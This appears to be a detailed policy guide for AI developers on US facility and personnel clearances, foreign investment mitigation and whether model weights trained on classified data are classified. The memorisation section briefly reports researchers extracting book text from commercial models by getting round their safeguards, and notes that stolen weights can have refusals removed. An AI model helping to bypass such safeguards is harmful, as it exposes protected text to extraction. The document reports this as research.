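*Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm guide from Cooley GO, estimates that the whole process takes three to six months, plus another six months to a year if the company has to reduce foreign influence. MITRE's interviewees similarly said that the foreign ownership part commonly takes 40 weeks or more.

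In its June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) set much shorter targets. It aims to vet 90 per cent of companies within 14 days of receiving the package and the rest within 30, and to put any foreign ownership measures in place in 45 days on average. These targets depend on a new computer system that DCSA expects to be fully working by the end of fiscal year 2027. Vetting companies faster would not in itself speed up their managers' personnel clearances. A developer with large foreign shareholders that starts in December 2026 should still allow about a year.

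### Inspection and reporting

A company's clearance lasts until the government ends it, but the company must continue to qualify for it. DCSA reviews the company's security at intervals that depend on risk, sometimes without notice. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify the result in writing.

GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended in 2026 that the Pentagon give DCSA's regional staff better analytical tools and assess how DCSA's "access elsewhere" centre responds to risk. The Pentagon agreed. The centre oversees companies that see classified information only at other sites, as many case A suppliers do.

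Between inspections, the company must report changes to its ownership, its key managers and its earlier answers about foreign interests. It must also report in writing any talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control, while those talks are still under way. Frontier developers raise money so often that reporting can become almost continuous. MITRE's interviewees complained that DCSA's computer system locks a company's file while processing one change, which delays the next. A developer should therefore tell its security officer about a funding round before signing the term sheet.

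If the company falls short, DCSA can invalidate the clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts. Existing work can continue if the customer agrees. Revocation is more serious, because the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

### Nuclear work

The Energy Department runs a parallel system for nuclear secrets. It alone sets the requirements for protecting Restricted Data, and it keeps its own records of cleared companies through an office in Albuquerque. Its personnel clearances also have different names. A Q clearance can cover Restricted Data up to Top Secret. An L clearance requires a less extensive investigation and covers Restricted Data only at the Confidential level, although it also covers ordinary Secret information.

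A developer that already has a final Pentagon clearance should not have to start again, because the rule requires agencies to avoid duplicating each other's work. The Energy Department must still decide whether the company may have Restricted Data, and it can add conditions through the contract. A developer that adapts a model for a weapons laboratory should ask about these conditions before it chooses staff for the project. The department's contractors can face civil penalties for breaking its classified information rules.

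### What counts as foreign influence

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power, even if unused, to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Foreign interests include foreign governments, companies organised abroad and any person who is not a US citizen or national, including a founder with a green card.

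The company discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The form has long asked about foreign holdings of 5 per cent or more in any class of shares, foreign citizens among the directors and executives, and anyone abroad who can control appointments to the board. It also covers contracts with foreigners, debts to them, and whether the company gets more than 5 per cent of its revenue from a single foreign source or more than 30 per cent from foreign sources combined. The government has since updated the form, so applicants should check the current thresholds. MITRE found that companies spend months completing the form and keeping it up to date.

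If a company answers "yes" on the form, DCSA weighs the risk rather than disqualifying the company. The factors include the foreign country's record of espionage, the sensitivity of the information and any government ownership. If the problem is foreign debt or income rather than foreign ownership, the company may be able to fix it by repaying a loan, amending a contract or finding more customers at home. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) gives the example of a major foreign contract that would bring in substantial revenue. An AI developer that sells computing capacity or model access to a Gulf government might have to report the deal even if that government owns none of its shares.

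These checks may soon reach unclassified work too. Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 extends them to many Pentagon contracts worth more than $5 million. MITRE found that companies interpreted the threshold differently, and urged the Pentagon to issue guidance immediately.

### State-linked investors in frontier developers

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all taken money from foreign state-linked funds. Anthropic named Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion round of September 2025. GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026, and Abu Dhabi's MGX also took part. MGX invested in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. Two months later, xAI listed MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and the Oman Investment Authority as backers. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which turned those holdings into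 smaller shares of a larger company. Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, and its two founders control about half of the votes.

The funding announcements did not give the size of each fund's stake, but the share of the company sold in each round limits what a fund could have bought in that round. Anthropic's February round valued the company at $380 billion including the new money, so all the investors in that round together bought about 8 per cent. The equivalent figure for OpenAI's 2024 round, at a valuation of $157 billion, is about 4 per cent. A fund may also have bought shares at other times, so its total holding could be larger.

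OpenAI has a larger foreign shareholder in SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, which put its stake at about 11 per cent at the end of 2025. SoftBank is a foreign interest under the rule, even though it is not a state fund. DCSA would want to know what rights each investor has under its agreement, since a 4 per cent shareholder with a veto over the budget may have more influence than an 11 per cent shareholder without one.

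### Measures to limit foreign ownership

If DCSA finds a company is under FOCI, the company cannot have access to classified information until it puts acceptable safeguards in place. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it while it negotiates in good faith, as long as nothing suggests classified information is at risk. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* compares the main measures, each more intrusive for the owner than the last.

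| Measure | When it fits | What it costs the foreign owner | Limits on classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | A minority stake with no right to a board seat | Very little; the board certifies each year that the owner is shut out of classified information | None specified |
| Security control agreement | A minority stake with a board seat but no effective control | It shares the board with at least one government-approved outside director | None |
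| Special security agreement | Foreign ownership or effective control | It keeps a voice on the board but cannot hold a majority | The most sensitive categories may need a national interest determination |
| Proxy agreement | Foreign ownership or effective control | It gives its votes to three cleared US citizens | None |
| Voting trust | Foreign ownership or effective control | It gives up its votes and the legal title to its shares | None |

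Outside directors are cleared US citizens with no previous ties to the company or the foreign owner. In *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, DCSA expects them to enforce the agreement while acting in the company's best interests. They and the cleared officers on the board form a government security committee. Its chair reports to DCSA each year and must agree to any change of facility security officer.

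Under a special security agreement, the company may need a national interest determination before it can have access to Top Secret information, Restricted Data, special access programmes, sensitive compartmented information or communications security material. This is a finding that giving the company access is consistent with national security. The agency that controls the information must agree, which for Restricted Data is the Energy Department. Congress has exempted some companies with owners in close allies such as Britain and Australia, but a company with an owner in the Gulf or Singapore would not qualify.

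A proxy agreement avoids this problem because the foreign owner no longer directs the company. The owner keeps the right to approve the sale of major assets, pledges of the company's assets or shares, mergers, dissolution and bankruptcy. Otherwise the proxy holders run the business, and the owner no longer makes routine business visits. The company must also be financially viable without the owner, which is hard for a frontier developer that relies on its investors for billions of dollars of computing.

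A security control agreement, like every stricter measure, also requires a technology control plan to keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they aren't authorized to see. DCSA can also require plans for electronic communications, shared services and office locations, and it doesn't treat the agreement as final until it has approved them. MITRE's interviewees said final approval could take many months to years.

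### Clearing the parent or a subsidiary

A developer can put its whole company through this process or set up a subsidiary for government work. The Pentagon's June 2025 contract notice said OpenAI Public Sector LLC had been awarded OpenAI's $200 million contract. Google also has a public-sector subsidiary. The company named on a contract is not necessarily the one in the group that holds a clearance.

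Clearing the parent is simpler in one respect, because the engineers who built the model already work there. But the chief executive and the board then need clearances or exclusions, and each change among them involves DCSA. If a subsidiary is cleared instead, the senior management official can be the head of a small unit. DCSA considers the parent and the subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent also needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. Otherwise, the parent can be formally excluded from classified information.

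DCSA looks at every owner up to the ultimate parent, so it will still review the parent's foreign investors if a subsidiary seeks the clearance. The subsidiary also needs enough staff of its own to do the work, because a cleared company can request personnel clearances only for its own employees and consultants. A parent engineer who has to repair the classified model may therefore need to transfer to the subsidiary or sign a consultancy agreement with it. The subsidiary will also need a licence from the parent to use and modify the weights.

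The company that signs the contract should get the clearance. A prime contractor needs a clearance at least as high as its subcontractors', even if only the subcontractors see classified information. A parent company that signed the contract and passed all the work to its subsidiary would therefore still need its own clearance.

### A sovereign fund at 6 and 30 per cent

Suppose a privately held American developer applies for a Top Secret clearance. A foreign sovereign fund owns 6 per cent of the developer's voting shares and has a board observer, who attends meetings and receives papers but cannot vote.

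The stake exceeds the form's traditional 5 per cent threshold, so the developer reports it and discloses the observer's rights. DCSA's example of a case for a board resolution is a British investor with 10 per cent and no right to appoint a director. The fund's stake is smaller, but its observer may hear about classified contracts, and a government owns the fund. A 2023 table published by NDIA, a defence industry association, includes a "special board resolution" for minority owners who lack control but raise concerns about influence. A special resolution is the most likely outcome here. It could require the observer to leave when the board discusses government work and to receive edited papers, but it would not affect the fund's votes.

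The fund then offers to raise its stake to 30 per cent in return for a board seat. DCSA recommends a security control agreement for a Danish company that holds 25 per cent and a board seat, so that type of agreement is the natural starting point. The developer would have to appoint at least one outside director, set up the security committee and write a technology control plan. It could still work on Top Secret contracts without a national interest determination.

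The answer changes if 30 per cent gives the fund effective control, perhaps because the other shareholders are scattered or because the fund can veto the budget or the choice of chief executive. DCSA would then look to a special security agreement or a proxy agreement. Government ownership makes the special security agreement less attractive, because 10 U.S.C. 4874 generally bars companies under foreign government control from Pentagon contracts that require the most sensitive categories of information. The Pentagon can waive the bar. The developer might do better to refuse the vetoes and keep the fund from gaining control.

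The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, may also review the purchase. Its review runs in parallel with DCSA's but has its own deadlines, and approval from one does not bind the other. Even a small investment in a company with critical technology can fall under the committee's jurisdiction if it comes with a board observer's seat. The developer should make the fund's purchase conditional on approval in both reviews, or it may sell the shares and then lose its classified work.

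### How applications fail

Most rejections result from problems with paperwork or a poorly explained need for access. Holland & Knight (2023) reported that in March 2023 DCSA was rejecting more than half of sponsorship packages and 70 per cent of the clearance packages that followed. DCSA's *Updated Sponsorship and Facility Clearance Package Submission Procedures* (2023) took effect that month to reduce repeated work, so rejection rates may be lower now. The new procedures also gave companies fewer attempts before DCSA removed them from the queue.

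*Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the five main reasons for rejecting a sponsorship. The company may have no obvious reason to see classified information, or the sponsor may be relying on a solicitation that does not require access before the award. The request may also lack authorisation from the contracting agency, include an incorrect DD Form 254, or contradict that form.

The first warning sign is usually a sponsor who cannot say which classified information the company's staff will need, and it appears before the company has filled in any forms. This is a particular risk for a frontier developer in case A, because officials may want its model without having decided whether its engineers will see any classified information. The developer should ask for a draft DD Form 254 early and compare it with the statement of work. Both documents should spell out the need for access, since one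 of MITRE's interviewees described reviewers who rejected packages because a fact appeared in the statement of work but not in the document where they expected it.

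## Getting the staff cleared

DCSA can vet a company's engineers while it is still vetting the company. Whether an engineer is cleared depends mostly on her private life, so the company has little control over the outcome.

### From nomination to decision

An engineer cannot apply for a personnel clearance on her own. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, her employer nominates her after determining that a task under a classified contract requires access. The employer must keep nominations to the minimum and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". The employer can nominate a recruit before she starts work if she has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of getting the clearance.

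An engineer applying for a clearance proves her citizenship, gives fingerprints and completes Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about her homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. The facility security officer checks that the form is complete but may not share its contents within the company. Investigators then search records and interview people where necessary, and some agencies add a polygraph test. A government adjudicator weighs the results against 13 guidelines, last updated in June 2017. The adjudicator considers the whole person and resolves any remaining doubt against the applicant.

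The guideline on foreign influence is likely to cause AI researchers the most trouble. The adjudicator asks whether a foreign government could use an applicant's relationship with someone abroad, such as a parent or close friend, to put pressure on her. The answer depends on the country, how close the relationship is and how strong her ties to the United States are, so the relationship is not disqualifying in itself. The guideline also covers foreign property and business interests, such as a flat in Shanghai or shares in a Dubai start-up. Past service to the United States may not outweigh such ties. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (2017), which decides contested contractor cases, refused a linguist a clearance because of his relatives in Iraq, even though he had already done similar work for the US military.

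Marijuana use can be a problem even for staff in California, where state law permits it. Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) explains that the drug guideline still applies to medical marijuana, although the federal government has moved it into a less restricted category. Past use does not always lead to refusal, particularly if it ended some time ago. Lying about it on the form raises a separate concern about honesty, which may be harder to overcome.

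Contested cases are slow. In *ISCR Case No. 25-01393*, Ross (2026) refused an applicant clearance over drug use and personal conduct 13 months after he applied. The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 25-00900* (Hogan, 2026) waited nearly 32 months for a refusal, including 25 months before DCSA set out its objections.

### Processing times

The latest DCSA figures for industry, which ClearanceJobs reported in September 2026, are averages in days for a first clearance:

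| Level | Opening the case | Investigation | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

These averages include every case. DCSA's older figures, such as 227 days for Top Secret at the end of 2025, left out the slowest tenth, so the rise to 243 does not by itself show that the process has slowed. The choice of measure makes a large difference. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) still uses the older measure and puts DCSA's Top Secret investigations at 60 days, although its figure also covers government staff. It also reports that DCSA's pending investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, found that the government later revised its published Secret time for one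 quarter from 104 days to 92 without mentioning the change.

A lapse in federal funding can lengthen the wait for a clearance. During the 2025 shutdown, contracting agencies had to confirm that new personnel clearances were necessary for work exempt from the shutdown, according to DCSA's *NISP Notification* (2025).

Some people can start sooner on temporary eligibility, still widely known as an interim clearance. DCSA may grant it if it has found nothing adverse, normally for no more than a year. Temporary Secret eligibility does not cover Restricted Data or communications security material. If DCSA withdraws temporary eligibility, the holder cannot appeal. The quickest route is to hire someone who already has a clearance, since DCSA takes about two days to approve a move within the Pentagon's system.

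### Compartments and continuous vetting

Staff with a Top Secret clearance still need individual approval from the agency responsible for a compartment before they can access its sensitive compartmented information. A contractor usually depends on its government customer to nominate them. The industrial security programme's advisory committee heard in March 2026 that problems with these nominations had lasted more than a year (NISPPAC, 2026). A developer that wants to tune a model on intelligence reports (case B) should therefore ask its customer how many compartment places it can offer before choosing the team.

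Vetting continues after someone gets a clearance. The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every few years, but now continuously runs automated checks on their criminal, financial and other records. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled. An alert from these checks may turn out to be trivial, but ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved one can stop an engineer from moving to a new contract, and that DCSA has given companies no reliable timetable for resolving alerts. Contractors have asked DCSA to involve the facility security officer earlier, because investigators sometimes cannot find the person an alert is about.

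### Staff who are not citizens

An executive order from 1995 limits ordinary clearances to US citizens, so green-card holders do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. Naturalised citizens qualify on the same terms as other citizens, and a second nationality does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

The exception is a limited access authorisation, which permits access to specified information, at Secret level at most, for one project. The company must show that the person has rare skills that the contract urgently needs, and that no suitable citizen is readily available. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* lists the required paperwork: either an official decision that the information may be disclosed to the person or an export licence, the endorsement of a senior official responsible for the contract, and an approved technology control plan. The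 person then undergoes the investigation normally used for Top Secret. The authorisation ends with the project, and any access beyond its scope counts as a compromise of classified information.

The authorisation excludes Top Secret information, Restricted Data, communications security material, intelligence, and anything the United States has not cleared for release to the person's own country. A British engineer might use it to maintain a Secret logistics model, but it would be almost useless to a Chinese engineer because the United States is unlikely to release the relevant information to China.

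How much this affects a developer depends on how many of its researchers are non-citizens. Companies do not publish that number, and no good public figure exists. The best-known statistic comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University. It found that about 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. That share includes naturalised citizens, and could include Americans who studied abroad, so it overstates the share who cannot get a clearance.

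There is less evidence on how many staff are non-citizens, so a developer has to count its own. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 H-1B beneficiaries (foreign workers on a temporary skilled visa) for Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. That count leaves out green-card holders and people on other visas, and may include staff who have since left. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) reports that international students earned more than half of AI-related master's degrees in the United States. However, many graduates leave the country or later become citizens.

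### A team of 40

Suppose a developer needs 40 engineers with Top Secret clearances. Thirty per cent of its suitable staff are not citizens, and it expects 15 per cent of nominees to withdraw or fail.

If 85 per cent of nominees are cleared, the developer should nominate 48 people to get 40 cleared engineers (40 / 0.85 = 47.1). If 70 per cent of suitable staff are citizens, it needs about 69 suitable staff to find those 48 (48 / 0.70 = 68.6). If each nominee's chance is independent of the others', 48 nominations give roughly a 70 per cent chance of at least 40 cleared engineers. Raising that chance above 90 per cent takes 51 nominations, from a pool of about 73. The rule against a cache means all 51 must have real work on the contract. The developer could instead nominate 40 and replace those who drop out, but each replacement starts a new wait of about eight months.

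If the developer submits the names on 4 January 2027, the average Top Secret decision would arrive around 4 September and the average Secret decision around 20 July. The team will be complete later than the average date, because the fortieth approval out of 48 will be one of the slower ones. The developer would be wise to promise a partial team in September and a full one around the end of the year, and to allow more time if the work involves compartments.

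### What a clearance does to a person

The engineer signs a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, that binds her to secrecy indefinitely, even after she leaves the company. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must check with an official before disclosing it. If she breaches the agreement, she can lose her clearance and any money she made from the disclosure, and she can be prosecuted.

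The agreement for intelligence compartments also requires her to submit relevant writing for government review before publication. For an AI researcher, this could include a conference paper or a blog post about the risks of military AI. The government can enforce this duty even if the writing reveals no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court awarded the government the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had skipped the review, although the government did not allege in the case that the book contained classified information.

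Cleared staff must also report parts of their private lives. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) extended the government's common reporting rules to all cleared contractor personnel. The rules cover personal travel abroad, which normally needs advance approval, and close continuing relationships with foreign nationals. At Top Secret level, staff must also report foreign bank accounts and foreign flatmates. In a laboratory that recruits internationally, an engineer may have to report a friendship with a foreign colleague.

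Someone who loses a clearance has little recourse in court. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a base that serviced Trident submarines when the Navy denied him a clearance, partly because of past convictions. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial, because the executive branch decides who can be trusted with secrets. Courts may still hear claims that an agency broke its own procedures, and some constitutional claims, but they rarely second-guess the decision itself.

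Contractor staff receive a written statement of reasons, can reply to it and have a hearing within the Pentagon before an administrative judge, and can then appeal to a board. The company must cut off their access as soon as it learns of a suspension, so an engineer who eventually wins may have been off the project for a year.

### Clearing laboratory staff in advance

Some people in the AI industry want the government to clear many more laboratory staff before a contract requires it. *Anthropic's Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Anthropic, 2025) summarizes proposals the company sent to the White House in March 2025, which included faster clearances for AI professionals and classified channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies. The rule against a cache of cleared employees makes it hard to clear staff in advance on a large scale through ordinary contracts.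 But the industrial security rule does not stop agencies from granting access to individuals they choose under other authority.

Supporters of clearances first cite espionage. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology. War on the Rocks (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture from its hardware's power consumption. Vetting staff would have stopped neither attack, though both examples support better security in general. The espionage case for clearances is stronger where a foreign service recruits or threatens an employee, a danger that Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* also raises. The same essay says that foreign intelligence services have stolen the government's own clearance files. A mass clearance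 programme would put the family ties and debts of many more AI researchers into such files.

The argument about shared threat information is better, because an agency that knows which laboratory a foreign service is targeting cannot give the details to a security team without clearances. Cleared staff would also be ready in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that clearance times and the citizenship rule make it hard for the government to bring in outside experts quickly during an AI crisis. Much useful advice does not need a clearance, though. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that agencies can share their experience of securing sensitive facilities even when they must withhold the intelligence.

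Congress has focused more on security standards and information sharing than on clearing large numbers of staff. The intelligence bill for fiscal year 2026 called for an AI Security Playbook, which ClearanceJobs described as covering personnel vetting, clearance decisions and the protection of model weights. Congress passed that year's intelligence legislation with the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Section 1513 of the act requires the Pentagon to develop security standards for its AI contractors that address insider threats, among other risks, but such standards do not give anyone a clearance.

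Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as reported in May 2026, would have the NSA run a three-year pilot to share threat intelligence with AI developers. The NSA could consider whether a company has cleared staff or is willing to have more, but it could not exclude a company for its political views. The pilot would be open only to developers that already serve the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, so a developer that refused such work would get no warnings through it, even if foreign spies were just as interested in its weights.

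Opponents also worry about losing talent. If the best projects or promotions went to cleared staff, non-citizens would have a reason to leave, and they have good alternatives. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent while China's rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Clearance policy did not cause that shift, but the smaller US share makes losing more researchers a greater risk. Just Security proposes that laboratories instead vet staff according to their access, with the strictest checks for the few who could move model weights or disable safeguards. This approach would include non-citizens and would not require a lifetime agreement with the government. The government could help under NSPM-11, which offers willing companies assistance with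 personnel vetting.

Having hundreds of cleared staff also gives the government more power over a company. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity firm, because it employed Chris Krebs, a former official who had disputed his claims about the 2020 election. Because of *Egan*, a company cannot count on the courts to restore its employees' clearances. Rahman reports that Anthropic warned in its securities filing of similar pressure, in the form of visa action against its staff in response to its policy positions.

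The same secrecy duties could discourage public criticism. Laboratory employees are among the few people who can tell the public that a model is unsafe, and those who have read classified threat reports must take care not to reveal them in any such warning. Those who have had access to compartmented information may also need the government's permission to publish. This is a strong reason to clear a small number of security staff, who need the intelligence most, and leave most researchers uncleared. The Senate bill would help make that workable by requiring the NSA to write procedures for removing sources and methods from reports so that more people can use them.

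## Deciding which parts of a model are classified

Once some of its staff have clearances, a developer has to know which files they may share with uncleared colleagues. Official guidance doesn't settle this for model weights. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system from within the National Archives, forbids agency staff to enter classified information into an AI system that connects to the internet or to any network not approved for such information (ISOO, March 2026). ISOO recognises that some systems may update their "internal parameters" with new information, but does not address whether the updated parameters become classified. A developer therefore has to apply the general test to each object separately.

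### The legal test

Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classifying information. An authorised official must make the decision and be able to describe the damage expected from disclosure. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or had someone produce it. The information must also concern one of eight listed subjects, such as weapons systems, cryptology or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. The order still defined the classification rules in August 2026, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and no replacement had appeared by early December.

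The requirement of a government link protects developers most, because the other requirements are easier to meet. The listed subjects include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which covers much frontier AI work, and an official can usually describe some damage. But the order does not define "control". The 1995 order it replaced defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. Under that definition, an agency that merely holds a copy of a company's file does not control it.

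Even when all four conditions hold, officials may not classify information to hide a violation of law, save an organisation from embarrassment or restrain competition. An agency that finds its new model performs badly cannot classify the results just to protect its own reputation or the developer's.

Officials also may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. A theorem about why large networks learn would normally be protected from classification, while a training method for missile guidance would not. Much AI research falls between these, since a general improvement in reasoning helps both a maths tutor and a missile designer. The order does not define basic research in a way that would settle such cases.

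Unclassified items can become classified as a compilation if together they reveal something that meets the test for classification and that no single item reveals. For example, thousands of routine maintenance records might show how many aircraft a base can launch on a given day. This rule matters to AI developers because training sets are large collections, but size alone does not make a collection classified. Someone has to identify what the combined items newly reveal, and the government link must still exist. A company's own collection of public web pages does not become classified just because a model trained on it can generate guesses about troop movements.

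### How a decision reaches the engineer

An original classification is the first official decision that a piece of information needs protection. Contractors make only derivative classification decisions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they can base these on a classified source document, a classification guide or the contract's security specification.

A classification guide lists which facts about a subject are classified, at what level and for how long. A guide might classify a sonar's maximum range as Secret for 25 years. An official responsible for the programme, or the agency's senior security official, must approve the guide personally and in writing. Because these guides list facts, one written for a sonar will probably not mention a file of model weights.

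The contract's security specification is DD Form 254, the same form that shows a company's need for a clearance. The Department of the Army (2014) treats it as being as important as any other contract specification. The form covers information the contractor generates as well as what it receives, so it is the natural place to settle the status of weights, logs and test results before work begins. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Completing DD Form 254* apply the form to contracts that require access to classified information. A developer in case A whose staff have no such access may therefore have no form, and should ask for written guidance another way.

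The Pentagon is changing how it records classification decisions. Lawrence's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that a memorandum of 5 October ordered a small trial of the Air Force's AI-aided classification tools within six months. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions. In an August notice, the Air Force had complained of outdated documents, high error rates and frequent over-classification. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the rollout in November. A single reference would help a developer whose military customers follow conflicting guides, but it won't include a rule on model weights until an official makes one.

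A company that thinks a classification is wrong can challenge it if its staff are authorised to hold the information. The agency must offer an impartial review and may not retaliate. The last appeal before the president goes to an interagency panel, which had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026. ISOO reported that more than half were there because an agency had missed its own deadline. A developer will usually do better to argue about the classification guide before it signs the contract.

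### Base weights

A developer normally trains its base weights with its own money and data, so the weights lack the link to the government that classification requires. Delivering the model to a classified network does not create that link, because the government holds only a licensed copy, as it does with commercial operating systems. An official could argue that a copy on a military server is under government control, but the same file would then be classified in one data centre and on sale in another. Officials can more plausibly classify facts about the delivery, such as which unit uses the model and for what. If the government paid a company to train a new base model, the link would exist, because the company would be producing the weights for the government.

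Base weights can contain classified information by accident. A training set drawn from the web may include leaked documents, such as the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Under the order, a leak does not declassify information, so a commercial model that reproduces such a cable may be reproducing classified information. There is no public sign that officials have treated a commercial model as classified for this reason, and doing so would achieve little while the cables remain online.

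### Adapted weights and what they memorise

Weights adapted in case B may be derivatively classified if they contain classified information in a new form. The order's definition of information covers any physical form, so a file can qualify if it contains information from the documents, even though nobody can read that information in it directly.

Research on memorisation gives good reason to think that a model's weights can contain text from its training data. To test for this, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage and check whether it continues word for word. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on the first Harry Potter book. For about 42 per cent of the book, the model could reproduce a passage of 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) at least half the time. It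 had memorised far less of most other books.

Safeguards on commercial products reduce the problem unevenly. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recovered about 96 per cent of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its safeguards, but only 4 per cent from GPT-4.1. They recovered 70 per cent or more from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 without having to get round any safeguards. These models are old now, and the results do not show how their successors would behave. They do show that a model can store text it refuses to repeat, and a spy who steals the weights can remove the refusals.

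Harry Potter is an extreme case because countless copies and quotations of it exist online. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that memorisation increases with model size and with the number of times a passage appears in the training data. A model would memorise less from a single intelligence report. But intelligence files repeat the same facts across cables, assessments and briefings, and fine-tuning often goes over each document several times.

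John X. Morris and colleagues estimated in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025) that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on file, called an adapter, without changing the base weights. At that rate, an adapter with 200 million parameters could hold 720 million bits, or 90 megabytes. A 2,000-word report takes up about 12 kilobytes, so the adapter could hold about 7,500 of them, and several times more if it stores them efficiently. The estimate comes from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters trained from scratch, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

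Tests of word-for-word copying also understate the legal problem, because officials classify facts as well as documents. A model can disclose a classified fact, such as an informant's name, without repeating any sentence from its training data.

The best technical counter-argument relies on differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one example can affect the weights. Google used it to train VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, and detected no memorisation in its tests. But the guarantee covers only single passages, so the model can still learn a fact that appears in many of them. VaultGemma also performed only roughly as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. An official might one day accept such evidence and rule a set of adapted weights unclassified, but few will want to be the first to do so.

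Courts have split on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. That same month, the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy because they did not store the training images. Neither ruling binds American security officials, but the Munich approach is closer to the order's wording because derivative classification covers restatement as well as exact copying.

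Whether a model trained on classified data is legally classified depends on the classification guide and on what the weights contain. Everforth ECS's *Securing Sensitive AI*, a vendor's blog post, states flatly that models trained on sensitive data inherit its classification. A company that cautiously treats the weights as classified must also choose a level. Nobody can mark parts of a weights file separately, so one Top Secret report among 100,000 Secret ones would make the whole file Top Secret. Someone who derives material from several sources must list them and apply the longest of their protection periods, so the developer needs a complete record of the training documents.

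Keeping the adapter in a separate file allows it to be classified while the base weights stay unclassified, at least until an engineer merges the two. Any model that the developer later trains on the adapted model's answers may also need to be classified, because those answers may contain classified facts.

### Plans to train on classified data

The Pentagon intends to make case B routine. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train versions of their models on military secrets, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. They would do this in accredited data centres, using copies of their models. Company staff would need clearances to see the data. The Pentagon would first test the approach on unclassified data.

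The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but that does not settle who owns the adapted weights. The classification test does not depend on who owns the weights, so if they contain classified information from the data, the company has to protect them even if the contract makes them its property.

Similar work is already under way on open models, whose weights anyone can download. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (December 2026) described further training of such models to speed up intelligence work for a Department of War customer. When this kind of training uses classified data, only the changes to the public weights need protection. But anyone who obtains the adapted weights can subtract the public ones and study what the training changed.

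### Training data, prompts and logs

Classified training documents keep the markings they arrived with. Labels, summaries and artificial examples that staff write from them are derivative material and need their own markings. Staff also need to check whether unclassified government documents reveal classified information when combined. The company's general training data has no government link and stays unclassified.

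A prompt that contains a Secret fact is Secret, and so is an answer that restates the fact. Logs of individually harmless questions can reveal what an agency is investigating, so the compilation rule probably applies to them.

The order calls for a person to apply derivative markings, and that person must be identifiable and trained within the past two years. A model can suggest a marking for its answer, but a trained person has to take responsibility for the marking. Until someone reviews the answer, the cautious practice is to treat it as classified at the highest level the network handles. Error reports need the same care, since a crash file sent to the developer may include the user's question.

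### Tests, code and safety reports

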